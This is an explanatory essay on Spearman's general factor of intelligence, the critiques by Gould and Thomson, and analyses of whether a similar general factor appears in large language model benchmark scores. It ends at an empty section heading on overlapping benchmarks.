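# Spearman's g, its critics, and the general factor in AI benchmarks

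## Spearman's 1904 study and the general factor

The general factor of intelligence, or g, is a single unobserved variable that psychologists propose to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, meaning that every test in a set, or battery, correlates positively with every other. Charles Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) gave the first statistical argument for a general factor. The dispute over what Spearman found has recently extended to large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, because their benchmark scores show a similar pattern.

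A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across the same people, on a scale from −1 to +1. If pupils who rank high in French also tend to rank high in mathematics, the two subjects correlate positively. A correlation of 0 means that a pupil's rank in one subject doesn't help predict their rank in the other.

Spearman came to psychology late. He left the army at 34 and was still a graduate student when the paper appeared (Revelle, 2014, *Charles Spearman*). The evidence at the time was mostly against him. A long programme of testing at Columbia University had found an average correlation of only 0.06 between students' laboratory tests and their standing in their courses. Spearman blamed careless measurement, because the Columbia examiners recorded the shape of each student's nose and gave 22 tests, all in 45 minutes.

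### The pupils and the table

Spearman's own subjects were fewer, and he tested them more carefully. He began with the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire, a hundred yards from his house, and tested them one at a time on pitch, brightness and weight. For pitch, he plucked two notes on a monochord, a one-stringed instrument, and narrowed the gap between them until the child could pick the higher note only about eight times in ten. He also tested younger children from the village, some adults, and the boys of an expensive preparatory school that mainly prepared pupils for Harrow.

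Spearman collected four gradings of intelligence without defining it in advance. At the preparatory school, he used the boys' examination order and a second version that adjusted for age by comparing each boy's rank in the school with his rank in age. At the village school, the teacher ranked the children for brightness by naming the cleverest, then the cleverest of the rest, and so on. For the fourth grading, common sense, Spearman asked the oldest girl to rank her schoolmates on their sharpness outside lessons. He then asked the second-oldest child to do the same, bringing the child in as the girl left so that the two could not confer. Their rankings correlated at 0.64.

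The famous table comes from the preparatory school. Of the 33 boys who took the pitch test, 22 were having music lessons, and they distinguished pitches much better than the rest. Spearman did not want the effects of practice to be mistaken for talent, so he dropped the other 11. A footnote in his appendix indicates that the figures for the school subjects, like those for pitch, are based on 22 boys.

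| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, but Spearman was struck by their order. Classics correlates most strongly with nearly everything, followed by French and then English, and the figures shrink from left to right and from top to bottom. He called this pattern a hierarchy and thought it far too regular to be chance, though it has one exception (mathematics correlates more strongly with music than with pitch).

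He was too confident about that. He put the margin of error on these correlations at a few hundredths, but by modern methods the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.40 in 22 pupils runs from about zero to 0.70. Dropping the 11 boys also helped him a little. It raised the correlation between pitch and classics from 0.60 in the whole group of 33 to 0.66, and the correlation between pitch and mathematics from 0.39 to 0.45. The order of the four subjects stayed the same.

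### Correcting for error

Spearman's other argument depended on a correction that he had worked out himself. Random errors of measurement pull a correlation towards zero, because noise in one set of scores has nothing to do with noise in the other. If one knows how well repeated measurements of each thing agree among themselves, one can undo the damage:

corrected r = observed r / √(agreement within the first set × agreement within the second set)

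In the village school, the gradings of intelligence correlated with the three sensory tests at 0.38 on average. The gradings correlated with one another at 0.55, and the sensory tests at 0.25. The corrected figure is therefore 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1.02 (Spearman printed 1.01). A true correlation cannot exceed 1, and he attributed the excess to chance. A second formula, based on pooled rankings, gave 1.04 and 0.96, which he averaged to 1.00. At the preparatory school, where the tests of brightness and weight had gone badly, he used musical talent as the second sensory measure and again got 1.00.

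Spearman claimed that whatever the sensory tests have in common ("general discrimination") is the same as whatever the gradings of intelligence have in common ("general intelligence"). This did not mean that anyone could have ranked the village children's intellects from their hearing, since the uncorrected correlations were modest.

To check the method, Spearman had a man and a woman shoot repeatedly at the same numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the correction raised this to 1.00, which was right because they were aiming at the same thing every time. Hearing, sight and the feel of a weight, however, are three different things, and Spearman counted everything they failed to share as error. That is a legitimate way to study only what they share, but it makes the result depend on one small, uncertain correlation. If the senses had correlated with one another at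 0.35 instead of 0.25, the corrected figure would have been 0.87, and a sample of 24 children is too small to establish whether 0.25 or 0.35 is nearer the truth.

Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". The phrase "or group of functions" matters because mechanisms that involve no single ability can produce the same table of correlations.

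### The one-factor model

In its modern form the theory is a single line. Put every test on a standard scale, with mean 0 and variance 1, and write a person's score on test i as

xᵢ = λᵢg + sᵢ

Here g is the person's standing on the general factor, also with variance 1. The loading λᵢ is how strongly test i is related to g. The remainder, sᵢ, is specific to that test (error included) and is unrelated to g and to every other test's remainder. Two tests can then correlate only through g, and it follows that

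rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

The model, fitted to the table, gives classics a loading of about 0.96 and music about 0.65. Their product is 0.62, close to the observed correlation of 0.63. French and pitch, with loadings of 0.88 and 0.67, fit less well, since their product is 0.59 and the observed correlation is 0.65. The model also explains the hierarchy, because it predicts that each column of the table is the same list of loadings multiplied by a different constant.

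This has a consequence that one can test without knowing any of the loadings. For any four tests,

r₁₃r₂₄ − r₁₄r₂₃ = λ₁λ₃λ₂λ₄ − λ₁λ₄λ₂λ₃ = 0

The left-hand side is a tetrad difference. With classics, French, pitch and music as tests 1 to 4, the table gives 0.66 × 0.57 − 0.63 × 0.65 = −0.03, which is close to zero. The largest of the table's 45 tetrad differences is 0.11. With 22 boys, sampling error alone could easily produce a difference that large, so the table is compatible with one factor but is not a severe test of it.

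In 1904 Spearman relied on the visible order of the correlations and on his correction formula. The tetrad test came later, and for some years he compared whole columns of correlations instead. By *The Abilities of Man* (Spearman, 1927), he had a margin of error for the tetrad difference and had made that difference his criterion. He argued that scores divide into a general and a specific part if and only if the tetrad differences are zero.

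The same book contains an example in which all the correlations are positive but the criterion fails, which shows that a positive manifold does not imply a single factor. An investigator named McDonnell had taken seven bodily measurements from 3,000 men. Head length and head breadth correlated at 0.40, and finger and forearm at 0.85. But head length correlated with finger at only 0.30, and head breadth with forearm at 0.14. The tetrad difference is 0.40 × 0.85 − 0.30 × 0.14, or about 0.30, which is too large to be sampling error with 3,000 men.

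Spearman reported that mental tests nearly always met the criterion, but he allowed exceptions. Very similar tests, such as crossing out every letter a and crossing out every letter e, correlated more strongly than the model predicted, which he attributed to overlap between their specific parts. In 1927 he counted two tests as different as long as the tetrad equation held. This makes the theory hard to refute, because tests that violate the equation can be set aside as too similar.

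### Factors and components

Many later studies, including most of those on AI, report a first principal component instead of a factor. The two often look similar in print, but a factor is a hypothesis that something unobserved causes the correlations, and that hypothesis can fail, as it did for the 3,000 men. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that captures the largest possible share of their total variance. Researchers can calculate one for any set of scores, whether or not the scores have a common cause.

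The first component also looks larger than the general factor because it includes some of the variance specific to each test. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, which uses data from a large British health study, reports that the first component accounted for 55% of the variance in four tests and the general factor for 40%.

With k tests and an average correlation of r, the component's share of the variance is roughly

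(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

This is exactly the share that an equally weighted sum would capture. The component uses the best weights, so its share is at least as large, and usually only slightly larger. For Spearman's table, with k = 6 and r = 0.61, the formula gives about 68%.

The first component's share of the variance depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. With an average correlation of 0.3, the share is 48% for four tests and 34% for twenty. Even with six uncorrelated tests, it would be a sixth.

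When all the correlations in a table are positive, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the first component has all-positive loadings. Finding such a component therefore adds no evidence for a general ability beyond the positive manifold itself. McDonnell's body measurements also have one. Their average correlation is 0.44, so by the formula the first component accounts for at least 52% of the variance, even though one factor plainly does not fit the data.

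### The positive manifold since 1904

The pattern has held up far better than one would expect from a table of 22 boys. In batteries of human cognitive tests, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in scores, though *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts the upper end at 60%. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports results from 217 Ecuadorian adults who took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between the tests were positive and large.

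Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, looked for exceptions to the pattern in nearly 100 existing datasets covering some 50,000 people. Fradera (2018), in *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that "general intelligence" is a human universal*, reports from the preprint that at least three quarters of the datasets yielded a single factor straight away, and that the first factor explained almost half the variance on average. Fradera rightly cautions that one factor in every dataset need not be the same factor in every dataset. Within a single population, at least, it does seem to be much the same. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large sample takes two different batteries, the two general factors correlate highly.

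The positive manifold has some exceptions. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) gave people 62 tests and found that 98% of the correlations (1,847 of 1,891) were positive. *g versus c* points out that published tables often contain correlations near or below zero, and suggests removing the items responsible from later versions of a test. That may be sensible test design, but it also means that some of the manifold's consistency comes from how test-makers select items.

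However, one factor does not fully explain the correlations between tests. Spearman saw a hint of this in 1904, when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones and found that what the Latin pair shared correlated with what the French pair shared at 0.86, below the usual 1.00. Later researchers found clusters of tests that correlate more strongly with one another than g alone can explain, and in the 1930s Louis Thurstone rotated the factors so that several separate abilities replaced g. The usual compromise today goes back to John Carroll, who reanalysed hundreds of datasets in 1993. His hierarchy has narrow abilities at the bottom, broad group factors such as reasoning with new material and the use of acquired knowledge in the middle, and g at the top, because the broad factors still correlate with one another. *More than just 1 g* describes the same three levels in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll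 model, which grew out of this work.

### Two meanings of g

All of this evidence concerns psychometric g, the statistical summary of the correlations. Psychological g would be a real capacity in the person that causes those correlations. One can accept psychometric g and still doubt psychological g. Burgoyne et al. (2022) argue that the g factor on its own only describes the positive manifold, and that explaining the manifold would require identifying the underlying mental processes.

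In 1927 Spearman wrote that g was "primarily not any concrete thing but only a value or magnitude", and he compared defining it to betting on a playing card from its back. But he also guessed that g measured a person's supply of "mental energy", which flowed through the whole brain and drove a separate "engine" for each kind of task. The efficiency of the engines would account for the specific parts of the scores.

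Spearman's evidence for a mental energy came mostly from people doing two things at once. In one experiment, a man pulled repeatedly on a spring while doing sums, and his pull weakened by about a fifth. This suggests that tasks compete for something limited within a person, but it does not show that people differ in how much of it they have, as g would require. Spearman allowed that a cautious reader could say only that the mind behaves "as if" such an energy existed.

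Few psychologists now defend Spearman's idea that g is a kind of mental energy. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes later proposals, including mental speed, but none has been generally accepted. Kovacs and Conway (2019) see no consensus on what a general ability would be in the mind or the brain, and prefer to treat IQ as an index of several specific abilities rather than a measure of one underlying capacity.

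## Gould's critique of treating g as a thing, tested on AI benchmarks

Researchers can run Spearman's calculation on AI models by replacing the pupils with models and the school subjects with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took scores for 591 LLMs on 12 tests from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. Every correlation was positive, and the average was 0.73, against 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They named it "artificial general ability". They avoided the word "intelligence" because their battery had no spatial tests, and because LLMs may show only achievement, meaning what they have picked up in training. (Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives their term as "Artificial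 General Achievement", but they left that question open.)

Their sample was less varied than it sounds. Nine of the 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The three tests of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test. Many models on Hugging Face are slight modifications of others, and Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of the entries to limit repetition.

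An earlier, smaller analysis had a different result. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 LLMs on 27 tasks and settled on three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next words of a text). Together, these explained 82% of the variance.

More recent results favour a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

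By these figures, the general factor is stronger in AI models than in people. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981, revised in 1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould questioned whether such a factor in people amounts to a general ability. Gould had used factor analysis in his own early research and accepted its mathematics, but he objected to reification, treating an abstraction as a real thing. He thought Spearman had drawn an axis through a set of correlations and then mistaken it for something in the head. John Carroll, whose hierarchy puts g at the top, defended factor analysis in a retrospective review of the book, *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)* (1995).

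### Things that rise together

Gould asked readers to imagine a table of quantities that had all grown over the same ten years, including his age, the population of Mexico and the price of Swiss cheese. They would correlate strongly, and a first component would capture most of their variance, but nobody would look for a single thing that explained it.

The example is weaker evidence about human tests than it seems. Age, population and cheese prices correlate because they all change with time. When people take a battery of tests at about the same time, the date can't explain why their scores correlate. Researchers can also adjust for differences in age, as Spearman did with one of his gradings at the preparatory school. But Gould was right that a large first component doesn't show what causes the correlations.

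AI benchmark scores do rise with release date, because later models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that this inflates its correlations between benchmarks. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Krakauer measured the effect on 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems in words), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. Yet all ten correlations between the remaining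 distances were positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance.

So release dates explain part of the AI result, but most of the pattern remains after adjusting for them. The adjustment may remove too much, because if later models are better due to some general ability, their dates partly stand in for that ability. But it doesn't remove differences between models released on the same date, such as a company's largest model and its small, cheap one.

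Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. The 64% comes from four models, and he accepts that it is only descriptive. For his significance test, he shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models, which removes any real correlation. With seven models, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty. Chance would produce such a figure more often with four models, so the 64% is weak evidence.

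His better evidence is a fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks between two successive groups of seven models. But the average score also rose, from 59% to 80%. As scores approach the maximum, the differences between models shrink and noise makes up more of the remaining variation, so the correlations can fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before. Haznitrama and colleagues found 75% in a much larger sample, which gives no sign of a collapse either, though they did not adjust for date.

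### Rotating the general factor away

Gould's second argument came from Thurstone's rotation of the factors. Each test can be drawn as an arrow, with a small angle between two arrows if the tests correlate strongly. When all the correlations are positive, the arrows form a bundle, and the first component is the axis that runs through the middle of it. Thurstone rotated the axes, without moving the arrows, until each axis lay close to a cluster of tests, such as the verbal ones, and none ran through the middle.

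A small invented example shows why the data cannot object. Take two verbal and two mathematical tests that correlate at 0.65 within each pair and at 0.33 across the pairs. One description has a general factor, on which all four tests have loadings of 0.7, and a second factor with loadings of +0.4 for the verbal tests and −0.4 for the mathematical ones:

within a pair: 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65

across pairs: 0.7² − 0.4² = 0.33

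Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. Each test has a loading of 0.78 on the factor for its own subject and 0.21 on the other:

within a pair: 0.78² + 0.21² = 0.65

across pairs: 2 × 0.78 × 0.21 = 0.33

The two descriptions predict exactly the same correlations, but only one contains a general factor. Gould asked how g could be an entity if it was "but one of numerous possible ways to position axes".

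The general factor is still present, though. The verbal tests have a loading of 0.21 on the mathematical factor only because the two kinds of test correlate. If the axes don't have to be at right angles, each test can load on one factor alone, at 0.81. The general factor then reappears as the correlation between the two factors, which is 0.33 / 0.65, or 0.51.

Rotating the factors doesn't eliminate g, and Carroll points out that Thurstone himself came to accept a higher-order g. Gould knew this, but he called the higher-order g weak and thought it just "a fancier way" of stating that the tests correlate positively. Carroll estimates that g typically accounts for about half of the variance a test shares with others, which is not weak. Gould was nearly right on the second point, because a higher-order g adds little to the positive correlations it comes from, so finding one after rotation doesn't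 establish g.

Burnell and colleagues found three factors in LLMs: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension correlates with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, and reasoning correlates with language modelling at 0.22. Spearman's one-factor model reproduces all three correlations, with loadings of about 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. This is unsurprising, since three loadings can usually reproduce three correlations, but it means that the same data can be described by three factors or by one general factor. The average correlation among the 27 tasks was 0.56, which implies that the first component explains at least 58% of the variance.

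The better evidence for separate abilities is that models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). Still, 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second dimension in a larger set of benchmarks. The first component explained about half the variance and had only positive weights. One other component was borderline significant, with positive weights for agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, and negative weights for video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic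 had concentrated on agentic coding, so this dimension may reflect a company's priorities more than any natural division among abilities.

Krakauer looked for separate abilities by subtracting the first component from the scores and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations turned negative, and the average was −0.24. He takes this as evidence of trade-offs, in which improving a model at one thing makes it worse at another.

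Arithmetic alone would produce that average. When the tests have equal loadings, subtracting the first component amounts to subtracting each model's own average standardised score. What remains must add up to zero for every model, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. If the remainders also vary about equally, the average correlation among them is

−1 / (k − 1)

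For five tests, that value is −0.25, and Krakauer's five benchmarks do have almost equal loadings. A group of models with one ability, plus random noise on each test, would give the same result.

The formula fixes the average correlation but doesn't determine which benchmarks correlate with each other. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59 after the subtraction, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, so hard reasoning may be partly distinct from routine execution. However, the second component accounts for only 7% of the variance, and Krakauer's shuffling test retained only the first.

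### Scale as a common cause

Even a general factor that survives both objections would only be a summary of correlations, and Gould's main complaint was that Spearman treated this summary as a cause. Gould noted that two different causes would fit g equally well. Some people may do well on most tests because they were born smarter, or because they were well taught and well fed, in homes with books and loving parents.

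Carroll replied that factor analysts know this. They use factors much as physicists use mass or force, to make sense of what they observe, and a factor's causal role is "only a hypothesis to be later confirmed or disconfirmed". This answers the charge of reification well, because inferring an unseen cause from its effects is ordinary science. But Carroll also concedes much of Gould's point, since the confirmation has to come from evidence other than the correlations. He cites some early evidence from neuropsychology and leaves the question of heredity and environment to other fields.

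AI researchers are better placed to look for causes, because developers know what went into their models. One common cause is scale, meaning the amount of training computation, the amount of training data and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. The gains were steep up to about 10 billion parameters and slower after that.

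The figures from Burnell and colleagues allow a rough check on how much scale could explain. Model size (on a logarithmic scale) correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. If size were the only thing these three had in common, the expected correlation between any two would be the product of their correlations with size, as in Spearman's model.

| | Expected from size alone | Observed |
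|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Reasoning and language modelling | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Size could account for most of the overlap, and with 29 models the rest could be chance.

But scale is a resource rather than an ability, more like the schooling and books in Gould's second explanation than like being born smarter. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2025), models scale and ability separately. Ordinary factor analysis does not model size separately, so its leading factor tends to become a proxy for it. In Kearns's version, scale influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some error. On data from a public leaderboard, this version fitted better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared.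 It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than a method based on principal components.

This is evidence against reading the dominant factor directly as an ability, but it doesn't rule out a general ability. More training might improve one general skill that lifts every score, or it might improve dozens of separate skills at once. Larger models would do better on everything in either case. The number of parameters accounts for less than a third of the general factor's variance in Ilić and Gignac's sample, although they had no measure of training data or computation for most models.

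Epoch AI describes two possibilities, a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. The cause of the general factor would then be closer to a company's budget than to anything in the model. Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent world. It cites as weak evidence that Anthropic's work on agentic coding had not by itself made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics at the time. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, but even that is inconclusive, because such training might improve performance on other tasks too.

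### Prediction outside the battery

A general ability should also affect performance on tasks outside the battery used to measure it. Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models have not been trained on and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general dimension. This is hard to do because outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on.

Haznitrama and colleagues tried something similar, giving ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models had to complete patterns, search boxes for hidden tokens without repeating a search, and sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. A model's average on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 standard benchmarks, as we would expect if there were a general ability.

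On the picture version of the pattern test, by contrast, the models' scores correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Ilić and Gignac note that in people, tests of reasoning with new material are usually among the strongest indicators of g. The models generally did worse with images than with text, so they may have failed to see the patterns rather than failed to reason about them. Both correlations are imprecise because so few models were tested.

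For most users it matters more whether a general score predicts useful work. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of "general capability". It estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from the results of models tested on several of them, and a model scores higher for doing well on the harder ones.

Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and individual benchmarks. Those same benchmarks go into the index, so the correlation doesn't test whether the index predicts performance on anything else. If Claudiness is real, two models with equal index scores could still differ on long agentic tasks, so a user who wants a model for such work would need to test it on that work.

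## Thomson's sampling model: correlation from overlapping components

A general score can predict performance on new tasks even if there is no general ability, as long as the new tasks use some of the same components as the old ones. Godfrey Thomson, a professor of education with a doctorate in physics, built a model of human test scores on this idea. He argued with Spearman for thirty years about why the scores correlate, but he did not oppose mental testing. Deary (2013) notes in *An intelligent Scotland* that Thomson's small research group in Edinburgh distributed more than a million tests in a single year.

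### Ten tests made of dice

Spearman thought that only a general factor could produce his hierarchy of correlations. He accepted that there might also be group factors, which only some tests share, but he expected these to produce separate clusters of high correlations. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, pointed out that this holds only if the groups don't overlap. They overlap if, for example, tests a, b and c share one factor and tests c, d and e share another.

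He demonstrated the point with dice. The total on a set of dice stood for a boy's score on a test, and two tests correlated if some of the same dice counted towards both. If one test uses n₁ dice, another uses n₂, and they have c dice in common, the expected correlation is

c / √(n₁ × n₂)

Test d, for example, used 20 dice and test e used 21. They shared five dice, so their expected correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.24.

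Thomson made ten tests out of 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 counted towards two to five. No die affected more than half of the tests, so there was nothing like a general factor. Yet the expected correlations formed a hierarchy like Spearman's. They differed from a perfect one-factor hierarchy by only 0.016 on average, and Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand people to tell the two apart.

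He and his students then threw the 145 dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. They applied the criterion Spearman was using at the time, which compared whole columns of correlations and should come to about 1 if there is a general factor. It came to 1.04, and a stricter version came to 1.01. Only four of the 45 pairs of columns qualified for the calculation, and a few of the weaker correlations were slightly negative. But Spearman had set the rules himself, and most of the studies on Spearman's list had no more than 36 subjects.

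Spearman objected that the overlaps were prearranged, and Thomson had indeed chosen carefully which tests would share which dice. Thomson answered that this didn't matter, because if a prearranged table can pass the criterion, passing it doesn't prove that a general factor exists. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction. As far as the mathematics went, he considered its existence "an entirely open question".

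### Random bonds

In Thomson's mature model, which didn't need a careful arrangement, the mind contains N bonds, his term for small elements that a test may draw on. He never committed to what they were, but thought that some might be inherited and others due to education. In the simplest version, all bonds matter equally and vary independently, so a person who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another.

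Test i draws on a random fraction pᵢ of the bonds, so it uses about Npᵢ of them. Test j draws on each of those with probability pⱼ, so the two tests share about Npᵢpⱼ. Putting these numbers into the dice formula gives

rᵢⱼ = Npᵢpⱼ / √(Npᵢ × Npⱼ) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

This equals √pᵢ × √pⱼ, the correlation that Spearman's one-factor model predicts when each test's loading is √pᵢ. Spearman would attribute the squared loading, pᵢ, of a test's variance to g, but in Thomson's model pᵢ is the fraction of the bonds that the test uses.

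In an example with 1,000 bonds, four tests use 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25 of the bonds. The tests' loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the expected correlations are as follows.

| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Test 2 | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Test 3 | | | 0.30 |

Tests 1 and 2 use 640 and 490 bonds and share about 314, so their correlation is 314 / √(640 × 490), or 0.56. Every tetrad difference is zero because the products of correlations 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168.

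Only about 28 of the 1,000 bonds appear in all four tests, and a longer battery would have fewer shared by every test. If ten tests each used half of the bonds, about one bond would appear in all ten. Every correlation would still be about 0.5, and the first principal component would account for 55% of the variance.

These are expected values, and in any actual draw two tests will share slightly more or fewer bonds. With 100 bonds, the correlation of 0.56 would typically be off by about 0.04, and with 10,000 by about 0.004. So the model closely reproduces the pattern of a single factor only if there are many bonds.

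Thomson claimed that "the laws of probability alone" would push the tetrad differences towards zero. Tredoux (2025), in a commentary on the dispute, correctly replies that the result also depends on what Thomson assumed about the bonds. If verbal tests drew mostly on one pool of bonds and mathematical tests on another, the correlations would form clusters. Thomson came to accept something like this. Deary, Cox and Ritchie (2016), in *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, quote him as saying in 1939 that education and life organise the bonds into "pools" and "clusters", which require additional factors.

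### Is it g under another name?

The two models predict the same correlations, so more or better test scores won't help us decide between them. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) worked out how to fit the bonds model to real data and concluded that the models are statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply very different things about the brain.

In his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010, updated 2025), Cosma Shalizi suggests looking at how people's true scores are distributed rather than at correlations. If g were the only thing behind the scores apart from noise, people's true scores on a battery of tests would all lie along a single line, whereas in Thomson's model they could lie anywhere. But stable abilities specific to each test would also scatter people away from the line, and most defenders of g believe in those too.

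Spearman objected, with some justification, that the bonds model left no room for people to differ. If there were 10,000 bonds, and each person had a 50% chance of having each one, about 95% of people would have between 4,900 and 5,100. Standardised scores would correlate just as strongly, but the underlying differences between people would be tiny. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary reply that people need not have the same number of bonds. But if some people have more bonds of every kind, the bonds are no longer independent, and the total looks a lot like a general ability. Bartholomew and his colleagues call this total "mental capacity" and describe it as analogous to g, though not equivalent.

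Tredoux argues that a bond that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson merely replaced g with "a gaggle of little gs". The psychologist Cyril Burt objected similarly in 1940 that a bushel of wheat is still a bushel even if one insists that it consists of innumerable grains.

They are right that the mathematics is the same, but independent pieces don't add up to a single ability in any useful sense. Improving a general ability would raise every score, while improving one bond would raise only the scores that depend on it and leave the person's other bonds unchanged. A hierarchy also doesn't require bonds that every test can use. The dice experiment produced one even though no die counted towards more than five of the ten tests.

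Tredoux's better objection is that hard problems need coordination. Something has to divide a problem into parts, keep the bonds from all working on the same part, and combine the results. Thomson's model doesn't explain how this happens, and whatever does the coordinating might itself be general.

### Narrow tests and damaged brains

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarises objections to the sampling model from the psychologists Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen. If the model is right, tests that use more bonds should have higher loadings on g. Complex tests do have high loadings, but so do some very narrow ones. Similar tests should also share more bonds than dissimilar ones, and so correlate more strongly. But forward and backward digit repetition correlate only modestly, while scanning a display and scanning one's memory, which seem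 unrelated, correlate strongly.

Both objections assume that one can tell which bonds a test uses by looking at it. Since nobody has identified a bond, Thomson's defenders can always say that a narrow-looking test uses many bonds. This defense protects the model but makes it harder to test. Jensen also complained that the model was too vague to refute directly. Still, some overlap seems unavoidable. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) observes that it appears impossible to develop a test that measures only one ability.

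Eysenck and Jensen's other objection is that brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest. If bonds were scattered at random, an injury that destroyed 5% of them would remove about 5% of the bonds used by each test. But neighbouring bonds may serve similar tests, in which case damage to one area would impair some abilities more than others. Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, compared several theories with the effects of damage to small areas of the cortex. They judged that the best fits were bond models and models in which a general factor and narrower factors each affect scores directly. So this evidence doesn't rule out either Thomson's model or g.

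Willerman and Bailey (1987) raise a more serious problem in *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*. They argue that some abilities correlate although they appear to be anatomically or functionally independent. If two abilities really share no components, overlap can't explain their correlation.

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, nevertheless argue that the bonds model can compete with Spearman's on equal terms, biologically as well as statistically. Deary agrees that modern neuroscience can't settle which model is right. That is enough to support Thomson's 1916 claim that the correlations don't prove a general factor, but not his later view that hierarchy is simply the natural result of chance. The question remains open in large part because so little is known about what a bond would be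 in the brain.

Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, replaces Thomson's unspecified bonds with processes that psychologists already study. As *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains, answering a test question requires some processes specific to its content, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. No process is necessary for every question, but many different questions require the executive ones. A strong verbal process can make up for a weak verbal one, but not for an executive failure. The theory also accounts for the broad abilities between g and individual tests, which Thomson's simplest model does not. Deary and colleagues are unconvinced, because psychologists' tests of executive processes are much the same as the tests that yield g.

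### Overlapping benchmarks

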